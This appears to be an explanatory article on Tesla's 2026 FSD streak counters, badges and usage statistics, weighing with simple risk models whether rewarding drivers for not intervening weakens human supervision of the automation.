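# Streaks, badges and usage metrics in supervised automation, and their effect on human supervision

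## Supervised automation and the streaks, badges and counters added to it

Supervised automation carries out a task while a person remains responsible for watching it and correcting it. Examples include a car that steers and brakes for a driver who must keep watching the road, and an AI agent that writes code for an engineer to check. In 2025 and 2026, some makers of these systems and some employers began rewarding people for using the automation more or interrupting it less. Tesla added a running count of miles without a driver takeover to its cars' main screen and showed digital confetti at round numbers. Some companies ranked employees by how much AI they used.

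In supervised automation, a person watches the machine to catch its mistakes. A reward for leaving the machine alone might make that person slower to act. It might also do very little, since a driver can ignore a number on a screen, and someone may even learn from a record of use where a system is weak. Few researchers have studied the features themselves. Direct evidence would come from comparing drivers who have a streak counter with similar drivers who don't. Much of the available evidence is analogy with pilots or users of language-learning apps, or inference from how a feature works, and both deserve less weight.

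### What the supervisor has to do

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 driver assistance, also called partial automation, controls steering and speed together while the human driver must watch the road throughout. The level defines who is responsible but doesn't limit how much the car can do. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that can start from a parking space, change lanes, follow a navigation route through its turns and park at the end. Tesla's release notes for these abilities are archived as *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026) by Tessie, a third-party app for owners. In the same notes, Tesla tells drivers to remain attentive and adds, "Do not become complacent." Some owners use FSD for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of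 their trips* (2026), and they remain responsible for the car on every trip. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also interprets Level 2 as requiring the driver's supervision, and it raised concerns about an FSD function that recommended the system to drivers who might not be capable of supervising it continuously.

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read code, edit files, run commands and run tests. An engineer describes a task in plain language, and the agent works on it for minutes or hours. The engineer has to judge whether the plan makes sense, refuse risky commands, stop a run that has gone wrong, and review the proposed changes before they are merged into the shared code. A reviewer can often take an afternoon, far longer than the second or two a driver may have to react. But a bad line of code may go unnoticed for months, unlike a bad steering movement,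 which shows at once.

In either setting, supervision means watching the system, noticing when it is or will soon be wrong, and stepping in in time. Any one of these can fail on its own. A driver reading a phone isn't watching. A driver with both eyes on the road may still not notice that the car is heading for a closed lane, and one who does notice may wait too long to see whether the car will correct itself. Similarly, a code reviewer may approve a change without reading it, read it and miss the bug, or notice something odd and let it through because sending it back would delay it by a day. An intervention is the act by which the person overrides, stops or corrects the system. In a car, it is usually called a takeover.

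Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, describe two ways that monitoring fails. Vigilance decrement is the decline over time in a person's detection of rare signals during a monitoring task. Automation complacency means checking a system less than its actual error rate warrants, usually after a run of good performance. Carmakers try to counter both with driver monitoring, which uses cameras or steering sensors to estimate whether the driver is attentive, and warnings and lockouts if the driver seems not to be. A camera can detect where a driver is looking, but not whether the driver has understood the scene or will act on it. One way to test those is a seeded error, a known fault that someone inserts on purpose to measure whether a supervisor catches it. Seeding errors is fairly easy in a code review but hard to do safely on a public road.

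### Streaks, badges and other game elements

Gamification is the use of game design elements in settings that are not games. The usual elements are points, badges, levels, progress bars, leaderboards, streaks and small celebrations when a person reaches a target. A streak is a count of unbroken repetitions that resets to zero at the first miss, so a person loses more by breaking a longer streak.

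Tesla also uses such elements where nothing needs supervising. Teslarati, a news site about the company, reports that owners collect badges for charging their cars and that nine outstanding users of Tesla's chargers in 2026 will receive free charging as a prize. A charging badge can at worst lead someone to take a detour, so less is at stake than when a badge rewards conduct at the wheel.

A usage reward is any streak, badge, score, ranking or celebration that a person earns by using the system more or interrupting it less. Some are based on the amount of use, such as a usage leaderboard, which ranks employees by how much they use AI tools. This is often measured in tokens, the units of text a model processes. Tesla's *Safety Score*, a rating of driving, also rewards use, because its formula gives every mile on FSD a full 100. Other usage rewards are based on how little the person intervenes.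 An intervention-free streak, for example, is a running count of the distance or time since the person last intervened, and it resets at the next intervention.

Rewarding the amount of use encourages more hours of monitoring, which gives attention more opportunity to slip. A count that resets when the driver steps in penalizes intervention, even if the driver has been watching well and has noticed a problem. Both statements are inferences from the designs and do not establish how large the effects are. A reward for attention would instead depend on watching well or catching errors, regardless of the amount of use. The main legal question is whether a usage streak is a dark pattern, an interface design that steers people into choices against their own interest or intention.

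### From usage totals to confetti

Tesla sells FSD in the United States as a subscription at $99 a month, and in October 2026 it reported 1.74 million active subscriptions. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* that this figure includes owners who paid once, up front. Ten million active subscriptions is one of the milestones in Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's 2025 pay package.

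Tesla first showed owners basic statistics on their use of FSD in late 2025, with FSD version 14.2. The statistics appeared in a settings menu, according to the release note in Tessie's *Version 2025.45.6*. They showed total miles and the percentage driven on FSD, according to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana. A takeover barely changes that percentage, because the driver loses only the short distance driven by hand. The car logs FSD use in whole miles on a lifetime odometer, so outside apps have to estimate the distances in between. Tessie's *About Self-Driving Stats* describes rounding in FSD's favour, with a trip of under a mile counted entirely as FSD if there is any sign of FSD use. The app may therefore slightly overstate an owner's percentage.

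Enthusiasts were already keeping a different count, the number of consecutive miles driven on FSD without taking over. David Moss, a seller of lidar scanning equipment from Tacoma, Washington, reached 10,000 in December 2025. Days later he crossed the country from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, on the South Carolina coast, a 2,732-mile trip that took 68 hours. His streak ended at 12,961 miles in January, when snow and bitter cold in rural Wisconsin forced him to take over, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD takes owner on a 20,000+ mile joy ride* (2026). The tally came from FSD Database, a tracker built by the Tesla commentator Omar Qazi. It draws data from the car and records disengagements, when the system stops driving, to a tenth of a mile.

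Tesla began publicising this long run without interventions in March 2026, almost two months before it put a counter for such runs on the screen. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) presents the drive as a demonstration of the system's "reliability, capability and ease". According to Tesla North's *How to Drive 2,700 Miles Across the US with Zero Tesla FSD* (2026), the company also invited Moss to its Texas factory to make a video about the drive. The order of events suggests, though it doesn't prove, that Tesla built into the car a contest that its keenest customers had set up among themselves.

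In April 2026 Tesla announced a Self-Driving app for the touchscreen, available only on cars with AI4, the onboard computer that began shipping in January 2023. The app lets an owner subscribe with a single tap and shows a bar chart of FSD use and a streak measured in days. Reports differ on which days count toward the streak. TechCrunch describes consecutive days on which the owner used FSD, whereas Tesla Oracle's *The complete guide to Tesla’s 2026 Spring Update* (2026) describes days of driving "solely on FSD". Tesla's own note on the app mentions only "ongoing stats". Under TechCrunch's definition, a driver could take over ten times in a day and keep the streak, but under Tesla Oracle's, one errand driven by hand would end it. TechCrunch's is the more usual meaning of a usage streak, and nothing in Tesla's wording supports the stricter one. heise online's *Tesla*, a German report on the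 announcement, described the app as gamified, with streaks that would ideally motivate owners to take out or keep a subscription. It also said that the statistics apparently left out how often drivers had taken back control.

On May 17, 2026, Tesla released version 14.3.3, whose notes announce that drivers "can now see distance traveled in FSD (Supervised) without an intervention" and that the app will show their longest streak. Electrek's *Tesla increases Actually Smart Summon speed by 33% in new FSD update* reports that the live counter sits on the main display and interprets the feature as gamification meant "to discourage unnecessary interventions". By May 22, Qazi had posted a run of 1,000 miles on the new version, according to BASENOR's *FSD V14.3.3 Now Tracks Your Intervention-Free Driving Stats* (2026).

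The badges followed on June 12. Moss was backing out of a driveway when the screen showed four celebrations in a row, for 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 miles, each with the words "Streak Reached" and purple and pink confetti. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Now Celebrating Drivers Who Rack Up Big FSD Milestones* puts Moss's total then at 8,767 miles, so the celebrations were apparently for thresholds Moss had passed long before. Teslarati dates the live counter to version 14.3.4, in June, but the May release notes and Qazi's post rule that out. Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Owner Sets New Record* (2026) assigns only the celebrations to 14.3.4, which fits the other evidence.

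Moss's second streak included 3,760 miles across Canada in late May, after which Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president for AI software, publicly congratulated Moss. The streak passed 20,000 miles in late July and had reached 25,000 by August 10, when *特斯拉车主FSD连续零干预行驶超4万公里创纪录* (2026), a post by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reported another full-screen celebration and worries about safety. Moss's announcement of the 20,000 miles thanked three people for helping to "co drive". The record therefore belongs to a car that several people supervised, and the count cannot show how well any one of them did so.

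| Feature | First appeared | What it counts | What ends or resets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage statistics | Version 14.2, late 2025 | Total miles and the percentage on FSD | Nothing; the totals accumulate |
| Day streak | Self-Driving app, announced April 2026 | Consecutive days with FSD use, per BusinessGhana; days driven solely on FSD, per Tesla Oracle | A day without FSD, or, on the stricter account, any driving by hand |
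| Intervention-free distance | Version 14.3.3, May 2026 | Miles on FSD since the last intervention | A takeover |
| Longest streak | Version 14.3.3, May 2026 | The best run so far | Nothing; only a longer run replaces it |
| Milestone badges | June 2026 | Streaks of 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 miles | A takeover sends the driver back to zero on the way to the next badge |

### What resets the count

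Tesla's release note does not define an intervention, and journalists define it differently. Electrek reports that the counter returns to zero as soon as the driver takes over. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6)* lists taking the steering wheel, pressing the brake, and pressing the accelerator to escape a traffic situation for safety reasons. Teslarati lists braking, wrenching the wheel and cancelling navigation. All agree that taking the wheel ends a streak, and Richman (2026) notes in *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* that this applies even in an emergency. Everyday obstacles can also end a streak. Tesla North mentions drivers who must disengage FSD to get through a security gate or a narrow drive-thru.

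It is still unclear how the accelerator and the navigation button affect the count. Tesla Oracle's condition about safety reasons is hard to believe as a description of how the system works, because a pedal sensor registers pressure and can't detect the driver's motive. Tesla's wording suggests that miles driven by hand from the start, with FSD off, neither add to the count nor reset it, though the note doesn't say so explicitly.

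The terms owners use add to the confusion. FSD Community Tracker, a site where owners pool their records, separates disengagements from interventions and counts a light tap on the accelerator only as an intervention, so a drive with no disengagements could still include many interventions. Yet Tesla says Moss's coast-to-coast trip had no interventions, while Teslarati says it had no disengagements. Anyone comparing streaks from different trackers needs to know which of the two each one counts.

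Whatever the exact trigger, the figure on the screen depends on both how rarely the system needed correcting and how rarely the driver chose to correct it. A long streak can mean that the car made no mistakes or that the driver put up with them. Richman mentions that Moss had to sit through massive potholes and some wandering around parking lots. These were presumably small matters, but the counter does not record faults that the driver tolerates.

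Tesla collects some information about why drivers take over. After a takeover, the main screen shows a menu of reasons, which the release note presents as a way to "help Tesla improve Self-Driving" and which Electrek calls mandatory. Electrek dates the menu to version 14.3.2, one release before the counter, when the choices were Preference, Discomfort, Critical and Navigation. Version 14.3.3 changed them to Navigation, Parking, Critical and Other, so a driver who takes over out of preference or discomfort now has no obvious choice except Other. According to Electrek, the streak has already reset by the time the driver picks a reason, so the driver loses it even when reporting a critical failure.

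The counter appears to have stayed the same over the summer. Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), from late August, repeats the May wording and adds that owners can view and share their Self-Driving statistics from their phones. Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* has the same line about the counter. FSD version 15 began reaching early-access users in November. Its release notes, which appear in Teslarati's *Tesla reveals 2026 Summer Update with crazy fixes to Nav and more* (2026), don't mention the counter, but release notes mostly list changes, so the omission is poor evidence that Tesla removed it. The notes do list relaxed driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles and a 25-fold improvement in the rate of "critical" interventions. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* points out that Tesla gave no baseline for the 25-fold figure. This history doesn't show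 whether other carmakers, in China or elsewhere, reward assisted mileage; that would require checking what each carmaker's cars or apps count.

### The suspension rule of 2022

Tesla had earlier counted drivers' lapses in attention instead. According to Teslarati, people testing the beta version of FSD lost access after three strikes, later raised to five, for using it without paying enough attention. The December 2022 release notes, on the site Not a Tesla App, say that the car gave several audio and visual warnings for inattentiveness and, if these failed, switched the system off for the rest of the trip. Each forced disengagement counted as a strike, and five led to suspension. Takeovers by the driver, which Tesla wrote "are expected from the driver", did not count.

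By 2024, according to Tessie's *Version 2024.15.5*, the name had changed to "strikeouts", a suspension lasted about a week, and Tesla forgave one strikeout for every seven days without a new one. This forgiveness is close to a reward for attention. It works like a streak, with a timer that restarts at each lapse, but a driver keeps it going by staying attentive, and taking over from the system doesn't break it. Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, also mentions suspension for improper use.

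A driver who brakes early for a child near the kerb does what the 2022 rule expected but loses the streak under the 2026 counter. If the driver waits instead and the car happens to stop by itself, the streak grows.

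## The case that usage rewards weaken supervision

Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester, objected to Tesla's live counter within hours of its release in May 2026. According to Tesla Oracle, he wrote that it "incentivizes not disengaging when it might be necessary" and implored other owners not to let a streak push them into a bad decision. Iqtidar Ali, who wrote the Tesla Oracle article, agreed that owners would probably intervene less and passed the concern to Tesla's AI team. *Issue 410* of Tesletter, a newsletter for owners, mentions unnamed "safety testers" who feared that drivers would take risks to keep a streak alive, but this may refer only to Cook.

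Journalists had already criticised the day streak. Jalopnik's *Tesla Gamifies The Advanced Driver-Assistance Software It Wrongly Calls 'Full Self-Driving'* compares it to streaks on the messaging app Snapchat and predicts more distracted drivers and more use of FSD "in situations where they really shouldn't". In *Tesla Is Gamifying Full Self-Driving With Streaks, Stats, and One-Tap Subscriptions*, da Costa compares it to the language app Duolingo and argues that techniques for keeping people on social media now influence when they let a car drive. Electrek was milder about the live counter, which it saw as gamification but also called "a nice addition". The reader who wrote the top comment worried that drivers wouldn't step in until it was too late to avoid an accident.

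Human-factors researchers warned about trust in these systems before the streaks existed. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, said people trust self-driving technology so much that it is injuring or killing them (Bove, 2023). No road safety authority appears to have commented on the streaks. NHTSA came closest when it told Tesla that the function recommending FSD to drivers might encourage overreliance. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal warned that misleading safety statistics from Tesla could have the same effect (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

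Together, the critics describe five ways a usage reward could weaken supervision. It could increase the hours a person spends monitoring, tempt them to use the system in harder conditions, penalize them for stepping in, give them false confidence after a long clean run, and give them public status for not intervening. Reporters and drivers have seen similar versions of most of these effects where there was no streak counter, and nobody has yet shown that Tesla's counter causes any of them.

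### More monitoring, in harder conditions

A day streak or a usage percentage rises only with use, so an owner who cares about it will spend more time watching the car drive. Critics worry that people watch badly when a system rarely fails. In Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it’s making me dangerously complacent*, Fred Lambert, who has tested every version of Tesla's driver assistance for over a decade, says he became less careful after a few weeks of driving with version 14 every day. He estimates that the car goes a couple of thousand miles between critical interventions, or 30 to 40 hours in which the driver has nothing to do. The estimate in hours assumes motorway speeds, and at an average of 25 mph in town, 2,000 miles would take 80 hours.

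Other drivers and testers describe the same problem. Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division, crashed while using FSD. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) writes that the system's near-perfect performance can make drivers complacent. AMCI Testing, which evaluates cars, drove more than 1,000 miles on FSD in fair weather and concluded that the smoother driving would "lull a driver into a false sense of security" (Cannon, 2026, *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger*).

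Drivers have noticed complacency in themselves, but they attribute it to the automation's good performance, and none mentions a streak counter. The claim that a streak worsens complacency by adding hours of use is an inference. Studies of driver attention don't settle whether it does, either. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 drivers for a month to see how they adapted to attention reminders, but the cars had no streak counter.

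The counter's effect would be hard to isolate in crash reports from after May 2026. The same Tesla release, version 14.3.3, also gave drivers fewer alerts when they looked away, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla FSD Now Nags Less, And That Has Safety Critics Worried*, and either change could have made drivers less attentive.

The two kinds of streak work differently in harder conditions. An owner with a 60-day streak who wakes up to freezing fog has a reason to turn FSD on anyway, which is Jalopnik's concern. The distance streak gives the same owner a reason to drive by hand that morning, since manual miles probably don't reset it and a difficult road might force a takeover. But if the fog comes down halfway through a trip, the distance streak gives the owner a reason to keep using FSD.

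An admiring profile of David Moss, who holds the record for the longest streak, appeared on the blog of a vendor, DIY Wrap Club. It says Moss stayed on FSD in Wyoming through sustained 80 mph winds that had tipped over six lorries, and took longer routes around border checkpoints, where the driver must disengage FSD, "rather than risk a reset". The profile is a weak source, because it describes an on-screen count of uninterrupted miles in late 2025, months before Tesla added one. It also says Moss would have taken over at once if safety required it, and Moss did end that streak by taking over in the Wisconsin snow.

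### What a streak adds to the cost of a takeover

A simple decision rule captures Cook's objection. Let p be the chance that the car will fail in the situation ahead if the driver leaves it alone, L the loss if it does fail, and c the cost of taking over, such as the effort and a less smooth ride. A driver who weighs these steps in when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

A takeover also wipes out the streak. If the streak is worth s to the driver, the cost of taking over is now c + s, and the driver steps in only when

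p > (c + s)/L.

Suppose a failure is 1,000 times as bad as the nuisance of a takeover (L = 1,000, c = 1), and the driver values the streak at twice that nuisance (s = 2). The streak then raises the driver's threshold for taking over from a 1/1,000 (0.1%) chance of failure to a 3/1,000 (0.3%) chance.

The streak changes what the driver does in situations between the two thresholds. Suppose there are 1,000 of these, each with a 0.2% chance of failure. Without a streak, the driver takes over every time, at a total cost of 1,000, and nothing goes wrong. With the streak, the driver never takes over, and the car fails twice on average, at a cost of 2,000. The driver has still followed the rule correctly, because keeping the streak was worth 2,000 to them. Other people on the road share the risk but gain nothing from the streak.

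In that example, 998 of the 1,000 takeovers would have proved unnecessary. Electrek infers that Tesla wants to discourage unnecessary interventions, but a driver can't tell at the time which ones are unnecessary. A driver who waits will nearly always see the car handle the situation, which makes waiting seem wise.

Under this rule, the streak matters in doubtful cases, such as a cyclist whom the car may or may not have detected. At a 10% chance of failure, the expected loss is 100, and the driver will step in with or without the streak because that loss far exceeds both c, which is 1, and c + s, which is 3. The streak raises the threshold for taking over by a factor of (c + s)/c, which is three in the example whatever the value of L. This factor is largest when taking over is easy. For a precautionary tap on the brake, with c at only 0.1, the same streak multiplies the threshold by 21.

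A higher threshold also means a later takeover, because the chance of failure usually grows as a hazard gets closer. Suppose, for illustration, that p doubles every half second as the car approaches a closed lane. It then takes about 0.8 seconds to rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, and at 60 mph the car travels about 70 feet in that time. The simple rule also doesn't account for the danger that a late takeover may not work.

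Nobody has measured s. It could be zero for a driver who never looks at the counter, and it probably changes during a streak. A driver at 980 miles, close to a badge, has much more to lose than one who took over yesterday. Tesla's separate record of the longest streak should soften the loss a little, since a takeover doesn't erase it. Studies of streaks in other products bear on how large s might be, but trying to keep a streak going in those products doesn't put anyone at risk.

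The closest observed case of drivers being discouraged from stepping in involves Tesla's own test drivers. Business Insider interviewed nine who worked on a programme called Project Rodeo. According to Electrek, those on its "critical intervention" team said Tesla trained them to wait as long as possible before taking over. The Drive reports that supervisors would tell drivers they had taken over too soon, even when a situation had become uncomfortable, and that drivers let cars run red lights and cross double yellow lines on public roads. The case is only an analogy, because a supervisor's criticism can threaten a job whereas the counter only shows a number, and because Tesla told these drivers to wait but tells its customers to stay ready to take over. Still, the test drivers said they put up with situations they thought dangerous because stepping in could bring criticism.

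Tesla has also increased c for every driver, with or without a streak. The menu for giving a reason appears immediately after a takeover, when the driver may need to look at the road. Electrek found that it stays on the screen even after the car is in Park.

### Status from not intervening

A streak matters more to a driver when other people can see it. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Just Drove 10,000 Miles Without Human Help* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the FSD Database tracker ranked owners' runs on a public leaderboard. A Cybertruck owner had recently attracted attention with a run of 1,200 miles. According to DIY Wrap Club, Tesla then featured Moss's cross-country drive on its website, and Musk reposted it. An owner with a ranked run who takes over loses a place on the leaderboard as well as the streak on the screen. BASENOR, which sells Tesla accessories, approvingly called the new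 statistics a "motivational benchmark for drivers pushing FSD to its limits".

Some owners already seek attention by neglecting supervision altogether. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes a social media genre of videos in which drivers sleep, play games with a controller or watch live television with FSD on. One driver boasts in a caption of having beaten the eye-tracking camera, and another hung a $20 bill over the cabin camera. The videos are direct evidence that people misuse FSD and post the results for an audience, but they aren't evidence about streaks, since none of the clips Lambert describes involves one. If anything, they show that owners don't need a counter to compete in this way.

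### What a clean streak proves

A long streak may also persuade a driver that the car needs less watching. Omar Qazi, the commentator behind the leaderboard, said in May that FSD was ready to drive customers' cars without supervision, and cited a 10,000-mile streak as evidence. Basenor's *Top FSD Tester* (2026) repeats the argument and calls a streak "a direct measure of autonomous competence".

If the car needs an intervention at a constant average rate of r per mile, and each need arises independently, the chance of getting through n miles without one is e^(−rn). Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, rn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

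For 1,000 clean miles the bound is 3/1,000, so the streak is compatible with a car that needs an intervention every 333 miles. The true rate may be much better, but the streak alone isn't enough to establish that. Qazi's 10,000 miles are compatible with one needed intervention every 3,333 miles. At that rate, a car driven 12,000 miles a year, roughly the American average, would need between three and four interventions a year, and without supervision nobody would make them.

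The table applies the rule to Tesla's four badges and to Moss's total in August. It also gives the chance that a car needing a critical intervention every 2,000 miles, about the rate Lambert reports for version 14, would complete each distance. The last column gives the chance that an ordinary human driver would cover the same distance without a serious crash, based on Tesla's figure, as given by Internet Info Agency, of one such crash every 660,000 miles.

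| Clean miles | Worst rate still compatible with the streak | Chance of a clean run if the car needs help every 2,000 miles | Chance that a human driver has no serious crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | one in 83 miles | 88% | 99.96% |
| 500 | one in 167 miles | 78% | 99.92% |
| 1,000 | one in 333 miles | 61% | 99.85% |
| 5,000 | one in 1,667 miles | 8% | 99.2% |
| 25,000 | one in 8,333 miles | about 4 in a million | 96.3% |

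Six in ten drivers of such a car would get the 1,000-mile badge without needing to step in, but about four in ten of those drivers would need to during the next 1,000 miles. In Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, Guy Mangiamele, the director of AMCI Testing, likewise says the car will eventually get something wrong: "Maybe it will take 500 miles or 1,000 miles."

A streak is even less informative about crashes, because crashes are much rarer. To be 95% confident that a car has at most one serious crash every 660,000 miles, someone would need about 2 million miles without one, or 165 years of average driving. Tesla's figure for cars using FSD is one every 5.5 million miles, which would take 16.5 million crash-free miles to support with the same confidence. Only a fleet could cover that distance. Both crash rates come from Tesla and are disputed. Senator Markey's office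 (2026) says that Tesla compares different kinds of crash outcomes and measures new vehicles against the entire US fleet.

The rule of three can make the car look more reliable than it is. It assumes that the driver stepped in whenever necessary, but a driver can miss a hazard and avoid a crash by luck. It also assumes that the car stays the same. Moss's second streak ran through several software releases, and miles on an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. The streaks that become famous are also the longest of many. If 100,000 owners each drove 1,000 miles in cars that needed help every 333 miles on average, about 5,000 would have a clean run to post.

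False confidence further reduces a driver's willingness to step in when doing so would end a streak. If a long clean run leads the driver whose threshold had risen to 0.3% to judge every risk at half its true size, the driver will step in only when the real chance of failure exceeds 0.6%, six times the original threshold.

Cannon reports that in AMCI's own evaluation, recent smooth driving led people to assume the car would go on performing well. Kyle Shanahan, the head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used FSD for years and told reporters he had "zero worries" on Autopilot at 20 mph, according to Carscoops. He crashed after reaching for a phone because he wrongly believed the system was on, so his case illustrates excessive trust but not a late takeover. The argument that a displayed streak increases this confidence beyond what the smooth miles produce by themselves is untested.

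### How a rewarded streak spoils the data

Interventions are also one of the main ways to judge how well FSD drives, and rewarding drivers for avoiding them makes them harder to interpret. Electrek pointed out in August 2026 that Tesla publishes nothing that would let outsiders tell whether fewer interventions come from better software or more tolerant drivers.

Suppose a car gets into ten doubtful situations every 1,000 miles and its driver intervenes in five of them, or once every 200 miles. Suppose Tesla then adds a counter, and the same driver intervenes in only two, or once every 500 miles. Judged by miles between interventions, the software appears two and a half times better, though it has not changed.

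Restraint also varies from person to person. In *A Tesla Completes Coast-to-Coast Journey Driving Itself the Whole Way* (2026), Zachary Shahan, who runs the clean-energy site CleanTechnica, praised Moss's drive but doubted having the patience to complete it without intervening. With Shahan at the wheel, the same car on the same roads would have produced a shorter streak. If version 14 needs critical help every 2,000 miles or so, Moss's 25,000-mile run in the table was either extraordinarily lucky, on easier roads than average, or partly a result of what its drivers were willing to tolerate, and the count can't show which.

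The takeover rule suggests that the distortion is smallest for the most serious interventions, since a driver facing an obvious danger will step in regardless of a streak. Tesla's claim of a 25-fold improvement in "critical" interventions for version 15 is therefore less vulnerable to this distortion than a count of all takeovers would be. It can still be distorted because drivers choose the label themselves from the menu, and several told Electrek that they tap a random option to clear the screen.

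Drivers also choose where to use FSD. Tesla concedes in *Article 39*, part of its safety dashboard, that its fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that these may influence when drivers turn FSD on. An owner protecting a distance streak has one more reason to use FSD only on easy roads, which would make the system look better than it is.

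Early takeovers also leave engineers with incomplete data. If test drivers intervene too early, engineers never see the moment that explains the car's decision, according to a former Autopilot engineer quoted by The Drive. But waiting for the car to make a mistake exposes other road users to it. The streak counter gives untrained customers a reason to wait, even though they have none of the instructions that Tesla gave its test drivers.

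A fixed rule for when to intervene would remove much of the ambiguity. AMCI Testing's *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards* (2024) proposed one. AMCI's drivers must take over whenever FSD puts the occupants, the public or other motorists at risk. With the software available then, they did so 75 times in 1,000 miles, or once every 13 miles. Evaluators still have to judge what counts as a risk, but they don't lose a streak when they intervene.

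## The case for usage rewards and statistics

Tesla seems not to have publicly answered Chuck Cook's objection to the streak counter. But it has argued at length that FSD makes driving safer, and some employers argue that people get better at using AI by using it more. Few of these statements are about streaks, so applying them to streaks is mostly inference.

### More use, fewer crashes

Tesla mainly argues that a driver supervising FSD crashes less often than a driver alone. In November 2025 Tesla wrote on its safety page that with FSD on and the driver actively supervising, "your likelihood of being in a collision goes down", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). In its dashboard for European regulators, Tesla credits the low crash rate to the whole arrangement, including driver monitoring, limits on the system, driver education,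 warnings and the driver's ability to take over. It also complains that international rules on driver assistance make such systems so inconvenient that the rules "prevent adoption of a system which provides a safety benefit".

If FSD is safer than manual driving, as Tesla claims, a streak that gets owners to use it more often prevents crashes and saves lives. Tesla policy manager Ivan Komusanac told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. That figure assumes that a Tesla on FSD replaces every vehicle in the United States, so some of those lives would be saved by scrapping old cars.

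Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Lemonade began cutting its per-mile rate by about half for miles driven on FSD, starting in Arizona. Lemonade advertises that "the more you drive with FSD, the less you pay," and cites Tesla's data for its claim that FSD miles are twice as safe. Tesla's own insurance gives up to 10% off certain coverages to owners who use FSD for at least half of their driving, according to Electrek. Both discounts reward usage, but a driver who takes over for a cyclist and then turns FSD back on loses almost no money.

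Tesla considers manually driven Teslas the fairest comparison for cars on FSD. In its February 2026 figures, cars on FSD had one major collision, meaning one that sets off an airbag or similar restraint, every 5.3 million miles. Manually driven Teslas with safety features such as automatic emergency braking had one every 2.2 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

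Part of this gap is due to owners using FSD disproportionately on highways, where crashes are rarer. The dashboard has enough detail to correct for that. From January to October 2025, FSD drove 1.9 billion miles in North America on Tesla's newer hardware, with 382 major collisions. At the rates for manually driven Teslas on the same types of road, there would have been about 750. FSD's major collision rate was therefore about half the manual rate, which matches Lemonade's discount.

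Newer European figures look better still. EVwire (2026) reports that FSD had no highway collisions in 41.9 million km between April and July 2026, compared with the eight or nine expected at the manual rate. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that such averages mix different drivers, vehicles and locations. Even if Tesla's figures are correct, they don't establish that rewarding drivers for using FSD saves lives.

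### How much worse supervision can get before the gain is gone

Set the crash risk of a manual mile at 1. Let r be the risk of an automated mile, with its supervisor, and a the share of miles on the automation. The total risk is then

R = (1 − a) + a × r.

Suppose r is 0.8 and a reward raises the automated share from 50% to 70%. Total risk falls from 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.90 to 0.3 + 0.56 = 0.86. But if the reward also makes people supervise a little worse, r goes up. If r rises by just 7%, to 0.857, total risk is back to 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.90 and the gain is gone. Such a small rise is enough because it affects all the automated miles, including those the driver was already doing, while the benefit comes only from the new ones.

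If r is 0.5, as Tesla's figures suggest, the same change in use lowers total risk from 0.75 to 0.65. The automated risk would then have to rise by 29%, to 0.643, to cancel the gain. In general, when the automated share goes from a to b, the rise in automated risk that cancels the gain is

(1 − a/b) × (1/r − 1).

The table applies this to Tesla's 2025 ratios of FSD risk to manual risk, again for an increase from 50% to 70%. The last column uses the upper end of Tesla's 95% confidence interval for each ratio, which is the least favourable value still reasonably compatible with its data.

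| Type of road | FSD risk, with manual at 1 | Rise that cancels the gain | The same, at the upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.550 | 23% | 15% |
| Arterial | 0.314 | 62% | 35% |
| Urban collector | 0.505 | 28% | 20% |
| Local access | 0.597 | 19% | 8% |

These margins are fairly comfortable, but they depend on a reward that moves a fifth of all driving onto FSD. Half-price insurance might do that, but a visual reward such as purple confetti probably wouldn't. If a badge raises the share only from 50% to 52%, a 1% rise in risk cancels the gain at r = 0.8, and a 4% rise cancels it at r = 0.5.

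The owners most likely to care about a streak also have the least room to use FSD more. Suppose an owner goes from driving 95% of miles on FSD to 97%. Even if FSD has half the crash risk per mile of manual driving (r = 0.5), a 2% rise in that risk from weaker supervision is enough to cancel the benefit. An owner already at 100% has no manual miles left to replace, so any harm to supervision is a net loss.

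The argument therefore applies better to a day streak or an insurance discount than to the intervention-free counter. Miles driven by hand probably don't reset that counter, so it gives an owner little reason to start using FSD on more trips. It may lead a driver to leave FSD on for the rest of a trip instead of taking over, but the FSD miles added this way are ones on which the driver had doubts.

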